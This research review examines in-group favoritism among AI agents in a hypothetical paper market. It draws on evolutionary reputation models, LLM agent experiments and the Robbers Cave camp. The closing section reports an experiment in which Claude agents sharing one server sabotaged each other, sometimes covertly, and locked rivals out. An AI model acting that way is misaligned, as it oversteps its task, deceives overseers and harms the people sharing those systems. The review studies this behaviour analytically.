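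A 90/10 split between two traits also led to significantly more prejudice than an even split, in a population that started with no prejudice and had S and P both at 0.5. Members of the small group are more likely to copy a successful prejudiced agent in their group because it is one of ten rather than one of ninety. Once prejudice has spread there, it reaches the large group through copying across the whole population. A new developer with a few agents in a market dominated by one rival would be in the small group's position. But the effect may depend on the small group having very few members, and could fade if the minority had thousands of agents.

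### How far the simulation applies

An operator can't simply adopt the 0.2 threshold as a target, because "in-group" doesn't mean "same developer" in this model. In a market with 50 Alder agents, 50 Birch agents and an in-group share of 0.1, if nobody is prejudiced, an Alder agent's in-group is the whole Alder family, and 90% of its dealings are with Birch. If each family is instead split evenly across the five levels of prejudice, the agent's in-group shrinks to 10, and its 90 outsiders include 40 Alder agents. If it picks outsiders at random, only half of all its dealings are with Birch, even though the in-group share is still 0.1.

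The threshold also comes from simulations with five traits and might be different with two. In an unprejudiced population, random matching would already give an in-group share of about 0.19 with five equal traits, but about 0.5 with two. An operator aiming for 0.2 with two traits would therefore have to steer agents away from their own family.

All the results use a single cost-to-benefit ratio, 0.7. Whitaker and colleagues argue that a lower ratio would lead to less prejudice, because an agent would lose less by helping agents that never help in return. This is plausible, but they don't report testing it. Their agents can also refuse to help but can't harm each other. A hostile bloc might sabotage outsiders as well, and this model can't show whether mixing would prevent that.

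The researchers do think the results could matter for machines. They warn that devices that share resources in one-off encounters could become prejudiced, since the agents in their model did so with almost no intelligence. The most doubtful assumption in applying the results to machines is that each agent has a universal, error-free reputation that every outsider can see. Three analytic models, which derive their conditions mathematically, drop some part of this assumption.

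### When outsiders see only the group's reputation

*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models donors who know the individual reputation of each member of their own group but know an outsider only by the reputation of the outsider's group. People similarly tend to see members of other groups as more alike than they are, which social psychologists call outgroup homogeneity. Reputations in the model are either good or bad. Each group is infinitely large, so one member's behaviour can't change what outsiders think of the group.

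Cooperation is then stable, with very few exceptions, if b times the in-group share of dealings is greater than c. An agent that stops helping anyone saves c each time it would have been the donor. Members of its own group notice and stop helping it, so it loses b in the in-group share of its dealings. Outsiders keep helping it because its group still has a good reputation. The agent therefore gains by refusing whenever its loss within the group is smaller than c. Cooperation needs the mixing rate m to be below 1 − c/b, which is 0.3 when c/b is 0.7.

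At the same cost-to-benefit ratio, the simulation requires an in-group share below 0.2, while Masuda's model requires one above 0.7. The results conflict mainly because the models assign blame differently, although they also define groups differently. In the simulation, an agent that mistreats outsiders loses its own standing with them, whereas in Masuda's model its whole group shares the blame, so the agent itself is barely affected. More mixing in Masuda's model therefore only gives agents more opportunities to take help without returning it.

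The same inequality applies to a population in which agents help everyone in good standing and to one in which they help only their own group (perfect favoritism). Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of behaviour and social norm. The norms differ in how observers inside a group judge a member's treatment of fellow members, how they judge that member's treatment of outsiders, and how observers in another group judge that member's treatment of outsiders. Agents help everyone only if observers take all three seriously. If a group's members can refuse to help outsiders in good standing without harming their reputation within the group, perfect favoritism can be stable.

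When observers have to apply one rule to all three, full cooperation is the only cooperative outcome left, and the rule must be either "simple standing" or "stern judging". Under both, helping a recipient in good standing is good, refusing to help one is bad, and refusing to help a recipient in bad standing is fine. They differ on helping a recipient in bad standing, which is good only under simple standing.

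No norm in the model supports both full cooperation and favoritism. Masuda therefore advises against urging people to treat outsiders better without changing the norm, since anyone who complied would be worse off. For the paper market, this suggests that telling Alder agents to trade fairly with Birch agents would do little unless other Alder agents also marked them down for refusing unfairly.

Masuda's analysis identifies which arrangements would last once established, but not which are likely to arise. It also assumes infinite groups, whereas a developer with only ten agents in a market could easily lose its good reputation because of one of them, and would have a reason to discipline that agent.

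### When each group keeps its own records

*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) models groups that each keep their own records of every individual, including outsiders. All groups judge conduct by the same fair rule, and agents ignore group labels. One observer in each group records every agent's reputation and shares it within the group. The observers occasionally make mistakes, independently of each other, and those mistakes are enough to produce in-group favoritism.

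Suppose Alder's registry in the paper market wrongly lists one Birch agent as a bad supplier. An Alder agent checks the registry and refuses to deal with it. Alder's records justify the refusal, but Birch's records show a supplier in good standing, so Birch's registry marks the Alder agent down for refusing. Birch agents then refuse to deal with that agent, Alder's registry marks them down in turn, and the disagreement spreads.

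How far it spreads depends on the rule. Under simple standing, if 1% of records are wrong and half of all dealings are within the group, agents help about 99% of their own group and 97% of outsiders. Under stern judging, they help their own group just as often but only half of outsiders, whatever the mixing rate. Stern judging does more damage because agents also lose standing for helping anyone listed as bad in the other registry.

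An auditor who swapped the family name on otherwise identical offers might find nothing wrong here. The agents do judge individuals by their records, but those records conflict.

Under simple standing, checking records is a stable strategy as long as the mixing rate is below c/b, or 0.7 in the running example. Above that, agents that help everyone earn more, because they never make a refusal that another group could hold against them. Under stern judging with very many groups, agents that help nobody can't invade if the mixing rate is below 1 − c/b, as in the group-reputation model. With two groups and c/b at 0.7, they can't invade if the mixing rate is below 0.4, but they can under random matching, where the rate is 0.5.

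*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) reaches similar conclusions with a model in which strategies can spread from group to group. When recipients gained twice what donors gave up and stern judging was the norm, cooperation fell from 0.93 when everyone shared one set of records to 0.71 with two sets. With three or more, it fell further and eventually stopped being stable. Under simple standing, cooperation remained stable with any number of groups, though with five or more the stable population included some agents that helped everyone.

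They also let norms compete by allowing individuals to move to groups that were earning more. Stern judging usually won, even when it started in the minority. Its followers cooperate well with each other and waste little on outsiders who won't reciprocate. So if agents could choose which registry to trust, they might drift towards the rule that is hardest on outsiders. The same competition would probably leave only one registry, because members of a larger group have the advantage of meeting more agents who share their records. Once all agents used the same records, the disagreements that caused the favoritism would disappear, though the smaller group could still fare badly until then.

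### When stereotypes turn positive

Stewart and Raihani (2022), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, studied agents that judge an outsider only by how the outsider's group has treated them. If an agent deals with n members of a group and k of them helped it in the last round, it helps any member of that group with probability r + s(k/n), where r is its baseline willingness to help and s is how strongly it responds to the group's behaviour. With r = 0.2, s = 0.8 and ten Birch partners, it helps each of them with probability 1 if all ten helped last time, and 0.92 if only nine did. If one Birch agent refuses to help, it keeps everything it would have given, but all ten become less likely to receive help.

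Stewart and Raihani call a stereotype positive if an agent is more likely than not to help a member of the group. Over long periods their populations switch back and forth between full cooperation and none. The time they spend cooperating depends on ρ, the proportion of cooperative strategies that can resist invasion by less cooperative ones. When n is large,

ρ ≈ (Ga / 2n²) × (b/c − 1),

where G is the number of groups and a is the rate at which agents copy members of other groups. Stereotypes are positive on average when ρ² is greater than β(1 − ρ)². Here β is a constant that depends on the payoffs and on how strongly earnings influence copying. At b/c = 5 its value is 0.0011, so ρ has to be above roughly 0.03.

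Because of the n² in the formula, dealing with twice as many members of each group cuts ρ to about a quarter. At b/c = 5, stereotypes stayed positive with up to about 10 partners per group, and at b/c = 20 with up to about 50. The simulation of prejudice used a b/c of only 1.43, for which the formula gives a ρ about one ninth as large as at b/c = 5, leaving very little room for positive stereotypes.

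Even where cooperation was common and stereotypes were positive, the strategies that evolved were often pessimistic, helping less than the group's past behaviour justified. Positive stereotypes could also turn negative after a shock. When Stewart and Raihani halved b/c from 5 to 2.5 and kept the groups as they were, some populations went from mostly helping outsiders to mostly refusing them. Relying on group reputations would therefore be a bad idea in a market where margins are thin or have just disappeared.

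In their model, stereotypes disappear when remembering individuals takes almost no effort, because agents do best by judging each partner separately. As the effort rises, agents sort others into fewer and larger groups. AI agents can look up a partner's record with little effort, so they should have less reason to stereotype than people do, provided they have a reliable database.

### Why the models disagree about mixing

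The models' conditions look contradictory side by side:

| Model | What a donor knows about an outsider | When cooperation across groups can last | With c/b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitaker and colleagues | Its individual record, discounted by prejudice | In-group share below about 0.2 | Mixing rate above about 0.8 |
| Masuda | Only its group's reputation | m < 1 − c/b, with strict judgement of how agents treat outsiders | Mixing rate below 0.3 |
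| Nakamura and Masuda, simple standing | Its individual record, as kept by the donor's group | m < c/b | Mixing rate below 0.7 |
| Nakamura and Masuda, stern judging | Its individual record, as kept by the donor's group | m < 1 − c/b with very many groups; agents help only half of outsiders | Mixing rate below 0.3 |
| Stewart and Raihani | How members of its group behaved last time | ρ² > β(1 − ρ)² | Not reported; at c/b = 0.2, up to about 10 partners per group |

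The second column explains most of the conflict. Mixing makes outsiders' opinion of an agent matter more to its earnings. If that opinion is based on the agent's own conduct, mixing rewards agents that treat outsiders well. If it is based on the conduct of the agent's whole group, or on records that its own group would dispute, mixing mostly exposes agents to losses that they can't prevent by behaving better. The case for frequent dealings therefore depends on individual records that all groups share. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* summarises wider research that supports this, finding that cooperation thrives when everyone agrees about reputations and can collapse when people hold private opinions.

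The findings on the number of groups also conflict, for a similar reason. More traits helped to reverse prejudice in the simulation. More groups make positive stereotypes more robust because each group is smaller, but they undermine cooperation when each group keeps separate records. A market with ten developers may be better off than one with two, as long as the ten don't each keep their own blacklist.

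The findings on learning scope do not conflict. Copying from other groups lowers prejudice in the simulation and increases ρ in the stereotyping model. AI agents may start at a disadvantage, because their learning scope is as narrow as possible if each developer retrains mainly on transcripts of its own agents.

A high mixing rate is also hard to keep up if agents can choose their partners, even when the records are good. Kessinger and colleagues found that agents that preferred their own group could spread through a less insular population under any norm that made group membership matter to earnings. The exception was when agents could earn more from dealing with outsiders than with their own group. Instead of forcing matches, an operator could therefore make outside dealings more profitable, for example by lowering the fee on sales between Alder and Birch.

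Other models support the idea that agents treat outsiders well only if outsiders affect their success. In *Redefining Fitness* (2025), dealings within groups favour cooperation and dealings with outsiders favour defection, so agents either stop dealing with outsiders or learn to treat them differently. *Super-additive cooperation* models competing groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. The agents came to cooperate with their own group but not with others, partly because their choices about outsiders had little effect on how well they did. Rival developers might create this kind of competition between groups if they replace unsuccessful models wholesale.

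Results like these depend heavily on who can reward whom. Schnell and Muthukrishna modelled indirect reciprocity between groups and concluded that it can't stabilise large-scale cooperation by itself. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, object that agents in that model can reward only members of their own group for a good reputation. If outsiders can't reward an agent for treating them well, the agent has little reason to do so.

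Group reputations aren't always harmful either. According to *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026), later work has found that stereotypes can help or hinder cooperation, depending on how agents share information about reputations. That work also found that stereotyping may spread even when it leaves the population worse off, so an operator can't assume that agents will give up group reputations just because everyone would gain.

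Real agents also may not judge each other the way the models require. Nearly all the stable arrangements depend on observers who distinguish between refusing a cheat and refusing an honest partner, so observers must check the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) describes the evidence that people do this as mixed. Language-model agents might do it more consistently if instructed to, but they would also bring habits from training that the simulated agents lacked. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) is one of the first studies to put language-model agents into a repeated donation game in which no pair meets twice.

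## The case for visible conduct and individual records: experiments on language-model agents

Agents in evolutionary models are prejudiced only if a rule or a mutation makes them so. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing about loyalty and rivalry, so agents built on them might take sides without such a rule or mutation. Early experiments suggested that they do, because agents with a meaningless group label treated others with the same label better. Yujiao Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* then traced most of this favoritism to what the agents had seen members of their group do. An operator can influence that, so supporters of this view want to make conduct visible, keep a record of each agent and take the most care over the first rounds.

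### Agents with meaningless labels

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, simulated 20 agents interacting over 500 turns. Half belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose to compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Each agent's trust score for every other agent started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A compliment raised trust by 0.15 on both sides, and a neutral reply left it unchanged. Agents saw their own scores before acting, so early differences in treatment could contribute to later ones.

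Lee ran 360 of these simulations on six small open models: Qwen3, Mistral, OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Falcon. No model's agents favoured their own group when labels were hidden, but agents on all six did when they could see their own label and their partner's. After 500 turns, these agents trusted their own group more by 0.014 (OLMo) to 0.100 (Qwen3), and the gap was still growing.

For example, in two consecutive turns of a Qwen3 run, a Kappa agent greeted its Tilon partner neutrally and then complimented its Kappa partner, although its trust score for both was exactly 0.50. Across all runs with visible labels, Qwen3 agents' rate of neutral replies was 30 percentage points higher for outsiders than for their own group.

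The trust scores depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. In a calibration run, Lee found that each percentage point of difference in treatment produced about 0.012 of trust after 500 turns, and about half of that came from the rule that a compliment raises trust on both sides. Lee also reports standardised effects of 0.84 to 4.52, but these compare the bias with the variation between matched runs, so they aren't comparable with figures such as the 0.08 in Lowe's review of contact experiments.

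An auditor could easily miss this bias, because no model criticised or gossiped more when the labels appeared, and for Llama no action became more or less common by more than 0.6 percentage points. The labels changed who received the compliments. Falcon's bias was a mild form of out-group hostility. Its agents trusted their own group about as much as agents trusted one another in the runs without visible labels (0.670 against 0.671), but they trusted outsiders less (0.624).

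Lee's instructions didn't mention competition, but a Qwen3 agent still justified a neutral reply with the words "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction". In another version, Lee told agents that groups compete and that sticking together could benefit them. The standardised effect was then smaller in four of the six models, partly because Llama, Mistral and Gemma complimented nearly everyone. The effect therefore seems unlikely to come from agents obeying a hint in the instructions. However, Qwen3 behaved worse when told about competition, and began to gossip about outsiders.

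In a further set of runs, Lee limited agents to two alliance offers or acts of cooperation in every ten of their own turns. The average trust gap was lower for all six models (for Llama it fell from 0.033 to 0.009), whereas it should have grown if scarcity made agents more tribal. However, compliments weren't limited, so agents could still use them to favour their own group.

Lee's later *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026) is closer to Tajfel's original experiment. As Chen describes it, Lee sorted agents into arbitrary groups and had each make a single allocation to others. The agents favoured their own group. Like Tajfel's schoolboys, they could keep nothing for themselves and had never dealt with the agents they were judging.

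*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tried to repeat this kind of experiment with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found only modest favoritism. But the model often refused to divide anything between groups. With no persona (an assigned character), it refused 23.8% of the time in one version of the task, but with a persona it refused only about 2% of the time. Its favoritism score therefore describes only the answers that its safety training didn't block, and a small change to the instructions can alter which answers those are.

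### Agents that believe their own side

In the paper market, an Alder agent might also have to decide whose information to trust. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values evidence. The agent answered a multiple-choice question alone, saw the answers of two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona, and then answered again. In the basic test, the two other agents gave different wrong answers. For questions the agent had first answered correctly, Lei and colleagues counted how often it switched to each wrong answer.

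On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o switched to the more similar agent's answer more often than to the less similar agent's. The difference was 4.3 percentage points when one agent was slightly more similar than the other, and 20.8 points when the contrast was greatest. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the difference rose from 0 to 35.5 points. This favoritism made agents ignore good advice. When the contrast was greatest, GPT-4o scored 87% if the similar agent gave the right answer but only 58% if the dissimilar one did, not much better than the 53% it scored when both were wrong. On a related test with 57 subjects, GPT-4o's bias was stronger in the subjects it found harder.

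These results are weaker evidence about groups than they look, because a persona contains more information than a group label. In the sample prompt, the software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist. Many people would trust the data scientist more on a technical question, whatever their own group. The agents also had to answer without reasoning first. When only one other agent gave an answer, its identity mattered less. GPT-4o adopted a similar agent's wrong answer 38% of the time and a dissimilar agent's 31% of the time, so most of the influence came from hearing any answer at all.

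The bias was fairly easy to reduce. It nearly disappeared when Lei and colleagues removed the other agents' personas. When they kept the personas, telling the agent to judge answers by their correctness, regardless of who gave them, reduced the bias more than two more elaborate methods did. One of those methods made the agent argue both sides, and the other made it consult imaginary advisers.

### What happens when giving has a cost

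In Lee's simulations, the label and the agents' shared history build up together, so it's hard to say how much each contributes to the final gap. Chen designed an experiment to separate them. Eight agents, named A1 to A8, form two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agents involved in each division get a record of it that includes everyone's group. A record might show that A7, a Blue agent, gave 4 points to a Gold agent and 6 to another Blue.

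After ten rounds, each agent has a log of about thirty events and makes a series of single decisions, each with no memory of the ones before. Chen compares decisions that differ in only one respect, such as whether the agent can see the labels. Favoritism is the number of points the agent gives its own group minus the number it gives the other group, and ranges from −10 to 10. Chen ran about 4,400 societies on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, which took 3.3 million calls.

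The task had two versions. In the costless version, the agent divides ten points between two others, and the instructions state that it will receive nothing either way. In the costly version, it can also keep points for itself, so each point it gives away reduces its own total.

With no history, showing gpt-4.1-mini the labels raised favoritism by 6.23 points in the costless version and 1.84 in the costly one. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points in the costless version, with a median of about 6. The median effect for those twelve fell to about 2 points in the costly version.

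Chen changed the instructions for gpt-4.1-mini one phrase at a time to find out why. In the original version, where the agent couldn't keep any points, it gave all ten to one side in more than half of its decisions. Deleting the sentence about receiving nothing cut this to 25%, even though the agent still couldn't keep any points. Adding the option to keep points cut it to zero. Chen's explanation is that choosing between two labelled strangers with nothing to lose encourages the model to act out group membership, and that it mostly stops when it must give up points to do so. The drop to 25% supports this, because deleting the sentence changed nobody's payoff.

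Part of the fall, though, happens because agents that keep points have fewer to give away. An agent that keeps seven points has only three left, so it can favor its own group by at most three. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model. When gpt-4.1-mini could keep points, it kept about four and favored its own group by about 2.6. As a share of what it gave away, the gap fell from about 62% to about 43%, so it did become fairer, but by less than the drop in points suggests. For models that kept more, we can't tell from the figures in points whether they became fairer or only gave less.

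The costly task also differs from the paper market because an agent in Chen's task loses nothing extra by favoring its own group. It gives up the same amount to award a point to an outsider as to a member of its group. In the paper market, an Alder agent that refuses a good Birch offer loses its principal 20. The relay race in Delhi is a better guide to that situation because discriminating reduced the runners' chance of winning the prize, but the runners were children.

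### What a shared history adds

Chen measured the effect of history by giving the agent the same choice with the same visible labels, once without its log and once with it. In the costless task, history added little for most models, as many already gave nearly everything to their own group and had little room to increase. In the costly task, history added about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

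| Model | Label alone, costless | Label alone, costly | Added by history, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

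The label and the history together account for all ten points that a gpt-5.6-terra agent gave to a member of its own group when it could have kept them all. History made nearly all the models more generous as well as more partial, and most agents with a log kept fewer than three points. A principal might not welcome this, because an Alder agent that has seen other Alder agents being generous to one another could start giving away its principal's money.

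The effect built up faster in some models than in others. Chen varied the length of the history from 0 to 20 rounds. Favoritism reached its maximum after two rounds in gpt-5.6-terra and after five in gpt-5.4, but was still increasing after ten in gpt-4.1. An operator who waits for a monthly report before checking for favoritism may therefore be too late with some models.

Agents with a history still favoured their own group when Chen hid the labels. This doesn't establish a lasting attachment to the group, because the agents knew from their logs that A3 was Blue and A6 was Gold. Chen tested this by giving the two candidates new random names and leaving the log unchanged. Favouritism then fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the labels were visible, changing the names made almost no difference on most models. The agents needed either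 a label or a familiar name to tell who belonged to which group.

Hiding model families halfway through won't help much if agents already know which names belong to Birch. Giving everyone a new name would remove the favoritism, but it would also erase each agent's record, so honest agents would lose the benefit of having behaved well. It would be better never to show the family and to give each agent a permanent name with its own record. Lee's runs with hidden labels were close to this design. Agents had fixed names and individual trust scores, and no bias appeared in 500 turns. Agents might still guess one another's family from their writing. However, *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested true, false and neutral family labels and found that the effect came from the visible label.

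### Changing what agents have seen

A history of live play combines many things, such as who was generous and who favoured whom, so Chen replaced it with ten-round scripts. In the polarised script, each group favours itself. In the even-handed script, everyone divides the points equally. In the reversed script, the agent's own group favours the other group. After reading one of these scripts, the agent made the costly decision about two familiar agents with their labels hidden.

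| Model | Polarised script | Even-handed script | Reversed script |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| gpt-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

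After the even-handed script, favoritism was between 0 and 1.6 on every model. After the reversed script, it was negative on all eighteen models, meaning agents gave more to the other group because their own group had done so. Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed preference for their own group and conform to what they have seen it do.

The reversal is the strongest evidence in the study, because the amount an agent keeps can limit the size of its favoritism but can't turn favoritism into a preference for outsiders. The reversal also answers the objection that models just repeat what they learned in training about Tajfel's experiments. A model repeating the textbook result would favor its own group, whatever the log contained.

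Chen also split the polarised script into two versions, one showing only the agent's own past choices and the other only everyone else's. Most models followed whichever version they saw. gpt-5.6-terra favoured its group by 6.33 points after seeing only its own favouritism, and by 8.43 after seeing only that of others. An agent can therefore treat its own earlier choices as a precedent, so an agent that happens to start out unfair may stay unfair for that reason alone.

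Unlike the agents in the evolutionary models, Chen's agents copied behaviour that earned them nothing, within a single log and without retraining. Conformity of this kind could spread cooperation or hostility much faster than evolution does.

### Models that start fair

Some of the newer models were fair in live play but favoured their own group after the polarised script. In live play, gpt-6-astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and neither the label nor the history had any noticeable effect. After the polarised script, it favoured its own group by 5.61 points. This bias was 0.23 points when it saw only its own past choices from that script, and 4.96 when it saw only other agents' choices. Live play had stayed fair because every agent began with an equal split, so every agent saw equal splits and kept making them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way.

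A developer that tested gpt-6-astra only among copies of itself would conclude that it doesn't take sides. Chen reports results one model at a time, so the study doesn't show what would happen in a market with different models. The scripts suggest that a few biased agents from another developer could lead it to take sides too, if enough of their behaviour appeared in the logs.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently again, copying generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own. It favoured outsiders by 3.23 points when its own group did, but favoured its own group by only 0.83 points when the group favoured itself. Chen takes this to mean that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. Developers may therefore be able to train agents to resist a bad norm, but the evidence comes from a single model, and the study doesn't identify what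 in its training was responsible.

### Running the first rounds of a market

If agents do what they have seen their group do, the paper market's operator should care most about the first few weeks. The operator could begin by matching Alder and Birch agents by a fixed rule, at a fixed price of 100, and letting every agent see the completed deals. By the time agents could choose their own partners, their logs would contain many examples of Alder agents dealing fairly with Birch agents. This fits Masuda's advice to change the norm before urging agents to behave better.

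Individual records let agents respond to a bad partner without blaming its whole group. In Chen's tests, the stronger models mostly followed an individual's record when it conflicted with its group's behavior. Chen also scripted a scandal in which a member of the agent's own group cheated in a tournament. With 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave the cheater nothing, while its favoritism toward uninvolved members of the group changed by less than one point.

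Isolated good deeds didn't much improve how agents treated the group either. Chen expected agents to treat the whole group better after a tournament winner shared the prize, but the change was no more than 0.15 points on all but the two smallest models. Agents seem to learn a norm from repeated behaviour, so an operator can't expect much from one well-publicised deal between Alder and Birch.

Nobody has yet tested whether the effect of a fair start lasts. Chen's agents made one decision after each script, whereas agents in a market would deal with one another for months and see one another's lapses. gpt-6-astra remained fair through ten live rounds, but it had started fair without any help. A sensible trial would give a model more prone to favoritism, such as gpt-5.6-terra, ten even-handed rounds, then let it play freely for several hundred more to see whether the favoritism returned.

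### How far the results carry

Agents in one society share a history, so Chen counts each society as a single observation, and each result for a model usually comes from only four to eight societies. That is enough to establish the large effects, such as gpt-4.1-mini's history effect (95% confidence interval 2.95 to 4.59), but not to rank models that differ by only about a point. Fifteen of the eighteen models come from one company, and the most capable Claude model wasn't among the other three.

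The results' sensitivity to wording is a more serious weakness. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 for gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 for gpt-4o. For the nine stronger models, it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings. Chen therefore makes the full claim only for those nine and gives the effect sizes a margin of about 2 points either way. Instructions for real agents vary far more than these, since every principal writes its own.

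The societies were also small. With gpt-4.1-mini, the history effect fell from 5.95 points with two members per group to 3.49 with nine, and Chen suggests that bigger groups are harder for an agent to reconstruct from names. The effect may not keep shrinking until it vanishes in a market of thousands. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) reports that interaction among language models can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects change in unexpected, nonlinear ways as the group grows.

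Finally, Chen's agents divided points, which differs from real work because they had no customers or deadlines and no way to check the quality of what a partner delivered. The nearest evidence from a live setting comes from Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents. Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed seven million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents over a year, and found that similar agents tended to connect and that agents influenced one another, much as people do. The finding on influence fits Chen's account of conformity. But agents on a social network may connect because they post about the same subjects, and they lose nothing by ignoring everyone else. An agent buying paper, by contrast, gives up money each time it turns down a good offer.

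## The case for settling goals first and limiting contact

Suppose one firm tells its Alder agent to buy all the recycled paper on the market by Friday, and another firm gives its Birch agent the same instruction. Even if both agents have dealt fairly for months, at most one can succeed. Supporters of settling goals first think hostility mostly starts with conflicting goals like these. They would also limit contact, because agents that deal with each other more have more chances to fight or collude.

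### Rattlers and Eagles

The best-known evidence that clashing goals cause hostility comes from a 1954 summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, which *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes. The researchers brought two groups of boys to the camp. The boys were about 11 or 12, came from similar Protestant families and had never met, so neither group had an old grudge. Each group lived apart at first and developed its own leaders, rules and name. The staff then ran a tournament between the groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and gave prizes only to the winners. The boys soon traded insults and raided each other's cabins, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag.

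Next the staff tried contact on its own. Over two days they brought the groups together seven times, for between 15 minutes and about an hour, to eat, watch films or let off firecrackers. The staff told the boys they could sit where they liked, then left them alone. Every time, the boys stayed with their own group. At one session a Rattler noticed that the pencils were "Eagle" brand and dropped his, and most of the other Rattlers did the same. The seventh meeting, a lunch, ended with both sides throwing bread rolls and mashed potato.

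The staff then introduced what Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* calls superordinate goals, which both groups badly want but neither can reach alone. They secretly cut off the camp's water, offered a film that the groups could get only by pooling their resources, and staged a breakdown of the truck meant to fetch food. It took the whole series of tasks to end the hostility. The share of friendship choices that went to the other side rose from almost none to 23% in one group and 36% in the other. The harshest ratings of the other side, such as "all of them are stinkers", fell from 21% to 1.5% in one group and from 36.5% to 6% in the other. On the way home, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone, though they knew it would have paid for everything they wanted themselves.

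Allport could have predicted most of this. The seven meetings had no common goal and no cooperation, and the adults had deliberately withdrawn, so they met one of his four conditions at best. But Allport treated a common goal as one condition among four, whereas Sherif thought almost everything else depended on it. While goals clash, Sherif argues, people dismiss good news about the other side, use meetings to trade accusations, and turn on any leader who tries to make peace. Mason, who led the Eagles during the tournament, later wanted his group to keep doing things without the Rattlers, but by then the groups had begun to work together and the other Eagles followed him less and less.

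### What the staff did to cause a fight

Later research has shown that the hostility was less spontaneous than it looked. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) drew on interviews with staff and boys who took part. The staff had picked athletic boys because they expected them to be more competitive. They inflated scores to keep the rivalry close, supplied the matches for flag burning, and let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the Eagles would go home if they lost. Perry also repeats the psychologist Michael Billig's 1976 point that these camps had three groups, because the experimenters were also a group.

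An earlier camp, in 1953, is more of a problem for the theory. The boys spent their first days together and made friends before the staff divided them. *Necessarily collectivistic* (Platow and Hunter, 2014) reports that competition then produced sportsmanship and mutual help instead of hostility, and that the experimenters faked a raid on one of the cabins so that the boys would blame the other side. Perry reports that when one winning team congratulated the losers, its senior counsellor called the boys "soft". *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments* (Tyerman and Spencer, 1983) studied Scouts who already knew one another well. Solidarity within the groups fell during the camps, although Sherif's theory predicted that it would rise.

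Competition therefore doesn't seem to be enough to turn people who already know each other against one another. The evidence that shared goals ended the hostility has held up better, but it comes from one pair of groups, with no comparison group. The tournament was over by then, so some of the hostility might have faded without shared goals.

The operator of an agent market is in much the same position as Sherif's staff. If it publicly ranked developers and gave all the next quarter's business to the winner, it would be running a tournament, and would be largely responsible for any hostility that followed among the agents.

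### Three agents and one server

Anthropic found that agents can fight even when they aren't divided into teams, as the boys at Robbers Cave were. Its researchers put three copies of the same Claude model on one server. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, so success for one meant failure for the other two. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers based the set-up on behaviour they had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

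Every model soon took the others' interference as deliberate, though each was only following its own instructions. The agents protected their own work and sabotaged the others' with growing aggression, sometimes disguising their actions. One Mythos Preview agent noted that its next step was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", then weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the server unusable.

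How an episode ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two of the older models, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most were settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

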